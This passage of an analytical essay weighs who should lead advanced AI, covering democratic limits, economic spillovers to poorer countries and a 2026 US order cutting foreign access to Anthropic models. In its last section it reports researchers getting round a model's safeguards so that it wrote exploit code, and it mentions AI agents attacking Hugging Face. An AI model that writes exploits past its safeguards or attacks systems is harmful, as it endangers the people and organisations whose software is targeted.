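Amodei admits that the last entry is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company. The second could be awkward too. According to The Decoder, critics of the essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the American immigration service track migrants. Amodei has an interest in how people see both groups, but if he were writing only to protect that interest, he probably would have left them off the list.

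He still wants democracies to lead, but compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He thinks they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He doubts that current American law is enough, because the government could probably record everything people say in public without violating the constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to it all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out who was disloyal. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge. His main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee these weapons.

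Amodei's ranking describes the danger before anyone has won. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first partly because China is the country most likely to overtake the United States, and an American victory by a wide margin would largely remove that possibility. The party could still oppress people in China, but for everyone else the most dangerous actor on Amodei's list would then be the winner. His argument therefore supports an American lead only if it comes with firm legal limits. He suggests new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment, but Congress and the states would find these hard to pass in a race measured in months.

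His limits would also protect Americans better than foreigners. He relies partly on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches but generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad. For them he proposes an international taboo that would treat some uses of AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and attack as crimes against humanity. A taboo would offer some protection, but a winner with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking it.

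### A government, several companies or an international project?

A government project would put the AI under elected leaders and the courts, and could probably guard it better than a company could. It would also give one executive control of the most powerful AI as well as the army, the police and the tax service. Secrecy could make the oversight largely nominal. The US-China Commission's proposal is modeled on the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman was vice president during the last months of that project, but he got a full account of the bomb only after he became president. Most members of Congress had voted to fund the project without knowing what the money was for.

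Competing companies can check one another. One company's model might detect a secret loyalty in another's, and a government that distrusted one supplier could switch. But the public doesn't elect these companies' leaders, and sometimes shareholders can't remove them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Competition also encourages companies to cut back on safety, and an intelligence explosion could put one company so far ahead that the others could no longer check it.

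Hadshar and Davidson weighed these problems in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed merging the developers, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power. They were unsure whether merging would reduce the pressure to race. Someone more worried about losing control of AI than about a coup could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

Neither arrangement gives foreigners a vote, but an international project could, because member governments would have their own engineers inside it and a share in its decisions. If seven of ten members had to approve any major use of the AI, no single leader could easily turn it against the other members.

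The project's weak point would be its data centres, which a host government could seize. Amodei worries that undemocratic governments might do this on their territory, and a project housed in Texas would face the same risk from the US government. Members could divide the computers among several countries, or design them to shut down unless several governments supply codes. Either precaution would slow the project, and every extra member would give spies another way in. A council of governments might also represent rulers better than the people they rule. And the project might never begin, since the US and China would each have to give up the chance of winning outright.

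### Citizens of the winning country

A victory could be bad for most citizens even without a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe how in their 2025 work on the "intelligence curse". They named it after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies.

Most governments get their money from taxes on people's work, so they have a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads, courts and hospitals. A government that gets its money from oil can neglect these without losing revenue. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did most of the work, governments would depend in the same way on a few AI companies, and educating a child would bring in no revenue. Companies that didn't need workers would have no reason to treat them well.

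But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor around 1970, and each then had an autocrat who ruled for decades. By 2010, 9 of every 1,000 young children died in Oman, compared with 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide good public services when they face a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help people after AGI, because surveillance could find the rebels and drones could defeat them.

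They are more hopeful about democracies like Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway had fair elections, honest officials and a free press before it found oil. A country might therefore avoid the curse if its institutions were already strong when AI arrived, whereas building them afterwards would be much harder.

Drago and Laine may also underrate voting. Retired people do little taxable work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because so many of them vote. If elections stayed fair, a jobless majority could vote itself a large share of the income from AI.

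Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population. He worries that without that need, a few very rich people could control policy even if everyone else still voted. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP in his day. Amodei calculates that the equivalent today would be $600 billion, and in January he put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. He recommends progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. But a government that believes it is in a race may hesitate to tax the companies it relies on to win.

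Some recent American figures look like an early sign of the curse. In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total earned in the economy), according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Workers will likely receive less than half for the year as a whole, for the first time since records began in 1929.

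The figure is weak evidence about AI, though. The share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), so nearly four-fifths of the fall had happened by that quarter. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains that helped profits outgrow wages largely came before the AI boom. Roytburg (2026) explains in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that they came from a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power and how much from changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). And a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, because wages can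 rise while profits rise faster.

The share fell by 1.8 percentage points in the latest year, after falling by an average of about 0.15 points a year since 1980. AI may have contributed without replacing many workers, for example by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power, but one year is too short a period to tell.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, thinks much depends on whether AI companies keep competing, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If they do, AI could become as cheap and widespread as the internet. If a handful of companies win, the gains may go mostly to their owners. Most Americans therefore have good reason to hope that no American company wins outright, even if they want their country to stay ahead of China.

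### Would a kind winner be enough?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people in other countries were not free even if the winner was competent and generous, cured diseases, sent everyone an income and left those countries alone.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to consider that person's interests or opinions. His main example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an order but could at any time, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit later suggested testing for freedom by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

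A small country that got all its medicines from a dominant winner would probably fail this test. Even without a threat, its government would hesitate to shelter one of the winner's critics or vote against the winner at the United Nations.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. In any society, enough people could band together to oppress someone, so if the power to interfere is enough to make a person unfree, everybody is unfree. It may make more sense to ask how likely interference is, and a trustworthy winner could do well on that measure. But a mob has to recruit members and hold them together, and most people have good reasons not to join. A leader with an obedient superintelligence would not need to recruit anyone. The winner would also have to stay trustworthy, and an American president leaves office after at most two elected terms,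 so people abroad would be relying on successors they had never heard of.

### Permanent values

A kind winner might try to solve the problem of bad successors by permanently building its values into the AI. William MacAskill warns against this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), calling it "value lock-in", where one set of values stays in force for an extremely long time.

Past rulers couldn't preserve their values permanently because they died and their heirs held different ones. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI would remove this limit. An AI could store an exact record of its founders' values, compare many copies to correct errors, and enforce those values indefinitely. Without rivals, such a regime might last for millions of years.

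Even well-meaning people should be wary of this power. In 1850 Britain was among the most liberal of the great powers and had abolished slavery in most of its empire. But it denied the vote to all women and most men, governed India without the consent of Indians, and could hang men for having sex with each other. Many British politicians of the time would have thought their values good enough to keep forever. Today's democracies have probably made mistakes that the people in them can't yet see.

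Some permanence might be welcome, since few people would regret a lasting ban on slavery. A winner could make a short list of prohibitions permanent and leave everything else open. But the winner would still be choosing that list for people who had no say in it.

Nick Bostrom tried to make the choice less partisan with his "common good principle" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle rules out using superintelligence to enrich only one country. It gives clear guidance on malaria, which nearly everyone wants to end, but very little on abortion, religion or the treatment of animals. The winner would still have to decide which ideals were shared widely enough to count.

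Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a more ambitious approach in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he would want box B if he knew more.

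One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. In principle, his proposal would do this very well. If Chinese and American developers both ran the same procedure on the wishes of all humanity, it would matter much less which of them came first.

The procedure has serious problems in practice. People's wishes might still conflict however much they learned, and the result could depend on the order in which they learned things. Nobody knows how to write the procedure down precisely. Yudkowsky himself later described it as too ambitious for a first attempt, and as a goal for developers who have already mastered alignment. Ordinary people also couldn't check that the winner had run it honestly. The winner would be predicting people's agreement instead of asking for it, and plenty of governments have claimed to know what their people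 would want if they were wiser.

### Safety and plenty before a vote?

Many people would find these worries remote. The mother of a child with malaria would surely care about getting a cure before she cared about her country's influence over the winner. She has no vote in Washington or Beijing now, and either government could already do her country great harm. If the winner were generous, she might save her child and lose very little freedom.

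This argument is hard to answer for someone in her position, but it assumes that the plenty would last without the vote. Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine, because its leaders have to face reporters and voters. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961 while local officials reported excellent harvests. The owner of a superintelligence could not claim to be unaware that people were hungry, but would still need a reason to care.

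Today's dependence on great powers is also only partial. If the United States turns hostile, Kenya can borrow from China, buy from Europe or run a model it has already downloaded. A decisive victory would take away most of those alternatives.

The cure doesn't necessarily require a winner either, because several competing countries or a slower international effort might discover it, perhaps a few years later. A child who is ill now could die in that time. But for people who are reasonably healthy and safe, and for those not yet born, the wait may be worth it to keep some influence over what comes next.

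### Whom do people abroad trust?

Non-winners' own opinions should count here, though pollsters have mostly asked them about less extreme scenarios than world domination. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China, while 48% distrusted the US and 60% distrusted China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

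These results give some support to people who favor an American victory. Trust in the US to regulate AI was ten points higher than trust in China, and at least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Israel trusted the US. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted China. But people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia were more likely to trust China than to distrust it, so the choice of winner may matter less to many of them than to people in Japan. Most Europeans distrusted both powers. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their own country to regulate AI and 47% not.

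These opinions could change a lot, and quickly, if a war or an unpopular president changed how people see the United States. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. The survey also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trusting a government to write rules for chatbots is very different from trusting it with a superintelligence that nobody else could resist.

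Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that more people trusted their own country and the EU with AI than trusted either the US or China. Most of the surveyed countries have no company at the frontier of AI development, and neither does the EU, so the governments people trust most with AI are mostly not the ones with a chance of winning the race.

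## Would the economic gains reach other countries?

A winner's AI could make other countries richer even if the winner had no wish to help them and they distrusted it. Argentine farmers used steam railways to export grain, though British engineers had not developed the technology for Argentina's benefit. How much of the gain from AI would spread this way is uncertain, and a country could lose power even if its income rose.

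### How inventions enrich other countries

An invention can help people abroad in several ways. They can buy the product, usually at a falling price. They can sell more to the inventing country, because its people have more to spend. Their companies can copy the invention, and anyone can use the knowledge its inventors publish. Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798 and never patented it. Within a few years, doctors were vaccinating people in India and the Americas.

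The economist Robert Jensen measured one such gain in Kerala, India, where mobile phones reached the fishing coast between 1997 and 2001. Fishermen began phoning from their boats to find out which port was short of sardines. They stopped throwing away unsold fish, their profits rose by about 8%, and their customers paid about 4% less. The foreign companies that had developed the phones received only the price of the equipment.

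*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates how much of an innovation's value innovators usually keep. Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making a shirt from $10 to $6. If its inventor can sell shirts for $6.28, the inventor keeps 28 cents, or 7%, of the $4 saving, and customers get the rest. The inventor's share then shrinks as competitors imitate the machine or design a better one.

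Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value innovators keep at first by comparing productivity growth with profit margins in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of the value, margins should have been clearly higher when productivity was growing fast. They were only slightly higher, which implied an initial share of about 7%. Data on patent renewals suggested that this share shrinks by about 20% a year. He concluded that innovators keep about 2.2% of an innovation's value over its whole life, with estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%.

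This is encouraging for non-winners, but most of the customers in Nordhaus's data were American, so 97.8% is not the share of the value that goes abroad. He also counts only profits above the normal return on investment, so a company could earn a great deal from its data centres without affecting the figure. He warns that spillovers between countries distort his estimate in a direction that is hard to determine.

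The figure is so low because competitors imitate quickly. In a similar calculation, an innovator that kept half the value at first, and whose share shrank by only 2% a year, would capture nearly 40% overall. A winner so far ahead that nobody could copy its AI might be in that position, so Nordhaus's estimate is a better guide to a close race than to a decisive victory.

### Why incomes stayed apart

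The income gap between Western countries and the rest of the world has widened, even though innovators keep so little of the gains. Average income in Western countries (a group that includes Japan) rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) looked for the reason in the history of 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries.

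Comin and Mestieri separated how late a technology arrived in a country from how much people then used it. On a graph of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, late arrival moves a country's curve to the right and light use moves it down. Delays averaged 42 years but shortened faster in poor countries than in rich ones, while the gap in use widened. Non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and the difference was larger for newer inventions. In their growth model, these patterns accounted for three-quarters of the increase in the income gap. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, and light use in the twentieth.

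They don't try to explain why use diverged, but one possible reason is that some countries lack what a technology depends on. A truck is less useful without good roads, and few farmers can buy a tractor without credit. Similarly, an AI that diagnoses pneumonia does little for a clinic that has no antibiotics.

Recent technologies give some grounds for hope. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the average delay had fallen from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Developing countries used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced countries did, but for 4G mobile networks the figure was 135%. The 4G figure overstates use because it counts everyone living within range of a network, including people who have no phone. The same comparison between the two groups of countries gives about 44% for the internet.

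AI has spread faster than any of these. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, 1.2 billion people were using it after three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so people there are still less likely to use AI. In some rich countries two-thirds of people use it, while in many poor ones only about 5% do.

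Better models alone won't close this gap. In a presentation of *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025) reports that only one in four city dwellers in Asia and the Pacific, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can use basic spreadsheet functions. AI may be easier to learn than a spreadsheet because people can talk to it, but they still need a device, an internet connection and a way to notice when it is wrong.

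### What could be different about AI

Most of the poor countries that caught up with rich ones did so through exports that relied on low-wage labour. South Korea, Taiwan and later China made clothes, toys and electronics for rich customers, then used the income to buy machines and train engineers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI will prevent other poor countries from doing the same. A call-centre worker in Manila can compete on price with an American who earns several times as much, but cannot compete on price with software that costs a few cents an hour.

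Economists often reply, correctly, that every country has a comparative advantage in something. Even a country that is better at everything gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the other countries a decent price for what they sell. If a robot can sew shirts for 50 cents an hour, a Bangladeshi doing the same work can't charge more than that.

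Countries that export raw materials could lose too. In a simple model that Korinek and Stiglitz use, competition gives the owners of natural resources a fixed share of world output. Suppose this share is 10%, and AI halves it by helping factories use less oil and metal. Even if output grew by half, the owners' income would fall from 10% to 7.5% of the original output, and they would break even only if output doubled. The danger to these exporters is less certain than the danger to labour, since a boom in robots and data centres might need far more copper than AI saved.

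Within one country, a government can tax the people who gain and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, so whole nations could end up poorer. They think China has already changed its economy enough that it may be among the winners.

Profits could also concentrate in the few places that own the best models and chips. A frontier model costs a great deal to develop but much less to offer to each additional customer, which favours a handful of very large companies. Suppose an accounting firm in Nairobi replaces staff who together earned $100,000 a year with an American AI that costs $20,000 a year. The firm and its clients save $80,000, but $20,000 leaves Kenya. Kenya as a whole gains if the former staff can together earn more than $20,000 a year in other work. If the AI cost $90,000, they would have to earn more than $90,000.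 Price competition between AI companies may therefore matter more to Kenya than which of them is ahead.

The former accountants could still be much worse off while the firm's owner prospered. Schellekens expects rich countries to pay for retraining, while countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines may lose jobs without having the money to cope.

A supplier can also keep more control over AI than over most earlier inventions. A company that rents out a model can raise the price, limit use or cut a customer off, and its government may order it to do so, whereas a manufacturer can't easily disable a tractor it has sold. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes how hard it is to escape this dependence. India is building its own models and public computing centres, but most advanced chips come from American designers and factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Even a home-grown model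 can come to rely on foreign companies through updates and connected services.

Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that AI will increasingly decide who gets loans, insurance and contracts, and will favour people whose work leaves digital records. A street trader who deals in cash may be a good borrower, but an AI lender would have no way to identify her as one. Without a loan she does less business and leaves even fewer records, so her next application is less likely to succeed.

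Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures for poor countries. In the best, expert advice becomes so cheap that where people live stops mattering. In the worst, rich countries no longer need poor countries' workers or customers and ignore them. They think something in between is most likely, with well-connected people in poor countries doing well while others slowly lose their place in the economy. Colonial powers exploited people because they needed their labour, and workers could sometimes use that need to resist, for example by striking. People whose labour nobody wants don't have that leverage.

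The paper offers an argument but no estimates, and some evidence suggests otherwise. According to UNDP, AI credit scoring in Mongolia has helped nearly 4,000 businesses borrow more than $70 million. AI may be able to assess borrowers whom banks used to turn away for lack of paperwork, though it can more easily help a business with some digital records than a trader with none.

### What economists expect from ordinary AI

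Some of the most detailed estimates come from *The Global Impact of AI*, by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund. They assigned each region a productivity boost based on how many of its jobs AI could affect, how ready its institutions and workers were, and whether it could get the technology. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do manual work. The researchers then ran these boosts through a model of world trade and investment.

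| Region | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, but the US gains twice as much as low-income countries in both cases. These figures assume that everyone can buy the technology freely. In another scenario, export restrictions and similar barriers halve the productivity boost in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, and the US gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better schools, networks and regulation would narrow but not close the gap in the model.

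In the model, foreign customers also benefit from cheaper American exports. AI greatly raises American productivity in services such as health care and education, which Americans mostly sell to one another. US prices therefore fall relative to prices abroad, and the dollar weakens in real terms. This makes American exports cheaper for foreigners but hurts companies that compete with those exports.

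Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues similarly expect generative AI to help advanced economies more than emerging ones in the near future, widening the income gaps between them. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, uses data on 56 economies and 16 industries.

UNDP is more optimistic about the size of the gains but just as worried about their distribution. Its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, and nearly $1 trillion to the output of Southeast Asia's ASEAN countries over a decade. But UNDP also warns that AI could undo some of the progress poorer countries have made in catching up over the past half-century.

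None of these forecasts is about superintelligence. Even in the IMF researchers' high case, AI adds only about half a percentage point a year to American growth. Their model also leaves out unemployment, so it can't be used to test whether AI will make large numbers of workers unnecessary. The model is good reason to expect unequal gains from AI like today's, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the winner's AI could do almost every job.

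### Richer but weaker

The US produces about 26% of world output. Suppose that superintelligence makes its economy grow by 20% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. If world output starts at 100, the American part rises from 26 to 161 in ten years (26 × 1.2¹⁰) and the rest rises from 74 to 99 (74 × 1.03¹⁰), so the American share goes from 26% to 62%. With steady populations, average income outside the US rises by 34%, but average American income goes from about eight times the average elsewhere to more than 35 times.

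No large economy has ever grown by 20% a year for a decade, so the example assumes AI far more powerful than the IMF researchers do. The 34% may not be a benefit of American AI at all, because the world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year anyway. To see what the winner's AI contributes, one has to ask how much of America's extra 17 percentage points of growth spreads to other countries:

| How much of the extra growth spreads | Growth elsewhere | Change in income elsewhere after ten years | US share of world output |
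|---|---|---|---|
| None, and exports lose value | −1% a year | −10% | 71% |
| None | 3% | +34% | 62% |
| A quarter | 7.25% | +101% | 52% |
| Half | 11.5% | +197% | 42% |
| All | 20% | +519% | 26% |

If a quarter of the extra growth spread beyond the US, incomes elsewhere would double in ten years, which few governments have ever achieved. Other countries would still become much poorer relative to the US, whose share of world output would rise from about a quarter to more than half.

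For most purposes the absolute gain matters more. A woman in Lagos who can afford a refrigerator and a good doctor is better off, however rich Californians have become. But relative income matters for goods in limited supply, such as platinum. If mines produce a fixed amount each year and every country spends the same fraction of its income on platinum, the share going to countries outside the US falls from 74% to 38% in the example with no spillover. Those countries get about half as much platinum even though they are 34% richer. The higher price would benefit countries that mine platinum and hurt those that import it.

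A country's relative gains also affect whether others can coerce it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states considering a deal ask who will gain more, because the one that gains more may later use its advantage against the other. Robert Powell showed in 1991 that this worry depends on how much states would lose by using force. If war would do too much harm to be worth fighting, a country can safely accept the smaller gain. Canada has little reason to fear American economic growth as long as an American invasion is unthinkable. A country without nuclear weapons would have much more reason to care about its share if the winner could disable its army with few losses.

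Output is only a rough measure of power, though. Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth. Yet twenty years later, Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War with steamships and better guns. A winner might therefore be able to coerce others long before it reached 62% of world output. Conversely, a country could produce most of the world's goods and still be unable to coerce a nuclear power.

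### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In ordinary economic growth, a leading economy doesn't widen its relative lead just by being bigger. If two economies each grow by 3% a year, their relative sizes stay the same. Tom Davidson of Forethought asked in 2025 whether AI could instead let one country outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone.

His argument depends on accelerating growth. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more of them, and they can discover better technology, which makes the economy grow even faster. Suppose one economy starts 50% larger than another, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If the larger economy starts out growing at 10% a year, the smaller one starts at 6.7%. After eight years, the larger economy has grown fivefold and the smaller one has slightly more than doubled. The larger economy is then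 3.5 times the size of the smaller one, even though neither has harmed the other or adopted better policies.

This is more worrying than the example with fixed growth rates, because a small early lead keeps widening. But this depends on each country's discoveries staying at home. If the smaller country could copy the larger one's AI and robot designs, its growth would depend on what the whole world had discovered. The leader might also run short of metals, land or energy and have to buy them from other countries, which could charge a high price. Davidson's argument is therefore most convincing for a winner that can keep its technology secret and supply most of its own materials.

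William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, want governments to prevent such a concentration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they recommend spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. They think AI could produce enough for everyone to live better than today's billionaires, but people would live that well only if the output reached them.

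### Medicines, schools and free models

Medicines are among the benefits most likely to spread, because most are cheap to copy once discovered. In 2013 the American company Gilead began selling a new hepatitis C drug, sofosbuvir, for $84,000 per course of treatment. The following year it agreed to charge Egypt, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, about $900. Egyptian companies soon made their own versions for less, and the country has since treated more than four million people.

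Egypt also had to test tens of millions of people to find those who were infected. A poorer or less organised government might have cured far fewer people with the same drug at the same price. This is the difference in use that Comin and Mestieri found. AI would not shorten every step either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in drug development than in mathematics or computer science, because experiments on people take time.

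Education could benefit sooner. In 2024 Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria, where secondary-school pupils used an AI chatbot in after-school English lessons for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. The pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who had not taken part, a large effect for a short programme. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons, since the comparison group had none. Still, the programme used a general-purpose American chatbot not designed for Nigerian schools.

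UNDP reports that digital tools give about 39 million farmers in Viet Nam up-to-date information, and that new forecasting systems in north-east India have doubled the accuracy of flood predictions. These services don't need the world's best AI, so their users could keep most of the benefit even if a winner didn't share its newest models.

Open-weight models make that easier. The best ones trail the frontier by months, and a delay of months reduces output much less than a permanently lower growth rate does. In the earlier example, the American economy grows to 6.2 times its original size in ten years. A country that followed the same path nine months late would grow to 5.4 times its original size. Its economy would be 13% smaller than without the delay, but far larger than if it had grown by 3% a year.

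To stay on that path, though, a country would have to use AI as intensively as the US does, which would require enough chips, electricity and trained people. Most poor countries have never managed this with earlier technologies. A delay of months would also leave a country much further behind during an intelligence explosion, and developers might stop releasing their best models because they had become too dangerous or too valuable.

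A country left with an old model would keep some benefits better than others. A model that can teach fractions or read a chest X-ray well today will still be able to do so in ten years. But a model that can protect a power grid from today's hackers may be useless against next year's, because the attackers will have better models.

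## How have leading states shared powerful technology so far?

Other countries would gain far more from a winner's AI if they could use its newest models and rely on continued access. Nobody has won the race, but governments already decide who may use powerful technology. In June 2026 the US cut off all foreigners from two of the most capable AI models, then relented after 18 days. It has shared nuclear energy, satellite navigation and Covid-19 vaccines on very different terms.

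### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws. It started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Early in June it said that about 150 more, in over 15 countries, would join, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This was a case of a leader sharing its best technology abroad, although the leader was a company rather than a state.

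On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The order made no exception for allies, or even for Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Foreign customers lost the best AI but could still use Anthropic's older models.

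Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code.

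If that is right, the order stopped Belgians from using something Chinese spies could already get at home. But Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down. Another explanation, which Tech Policy Press mentions and which rests on a single source, is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that no company could release a new model under that standard.

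Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. If the later order was partly a punishment, it is weaker evidence of how Washington intends to treat foreigners in general. It would also show that a hospital in Lyon can lose access to its AI because of a dispute it has no part in.

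The government needed little process to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had held in published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. Lutnick assumed in his letter that it was. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The State Department, which deals with allies, therefore had no formal part in the decision to cut them off.

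On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company had promised to work with the government on rules for future models and to report malicious use. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that he kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

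### How America's allies reacted

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, five days after the order. President Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they learned nothing from the episode and failed to diversify. A European Commission spokesman asked that any solution not be "discriminatory against partners". The leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted countries access to the most advanced models, but disclosed few details.

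Cybersecurity was the most urgent concern, because a country whose defenders lose the best tool for finding flaws is exposed if attackers get it without a licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview a week later, but the EU's cybersecurity agency could not.

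Despite their anger, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supplies that AI depends on, in late June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Europeans had just learned how much they depended on the United States, and one of their first steps was to move closer to it. That was reasonable, because Europe has no equal substitute for American models and may get better terms from inside the group. But it also suggests that a leading state can treat its allies badly without losing them.

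It is hard to tell whether the protests helped end the ban. The conditions reporters have described were all promises by Anthropic to the US government, and none gave allied governments any assurance about the next model.

### What foreigners have been able to use since

People outside the US have had good access to Anthropic's public models since July. Fable 5 came back worldwide, and the company has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5.1 was generally available to paying users at release, and tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, confirmed that the Emirates were a supported country.

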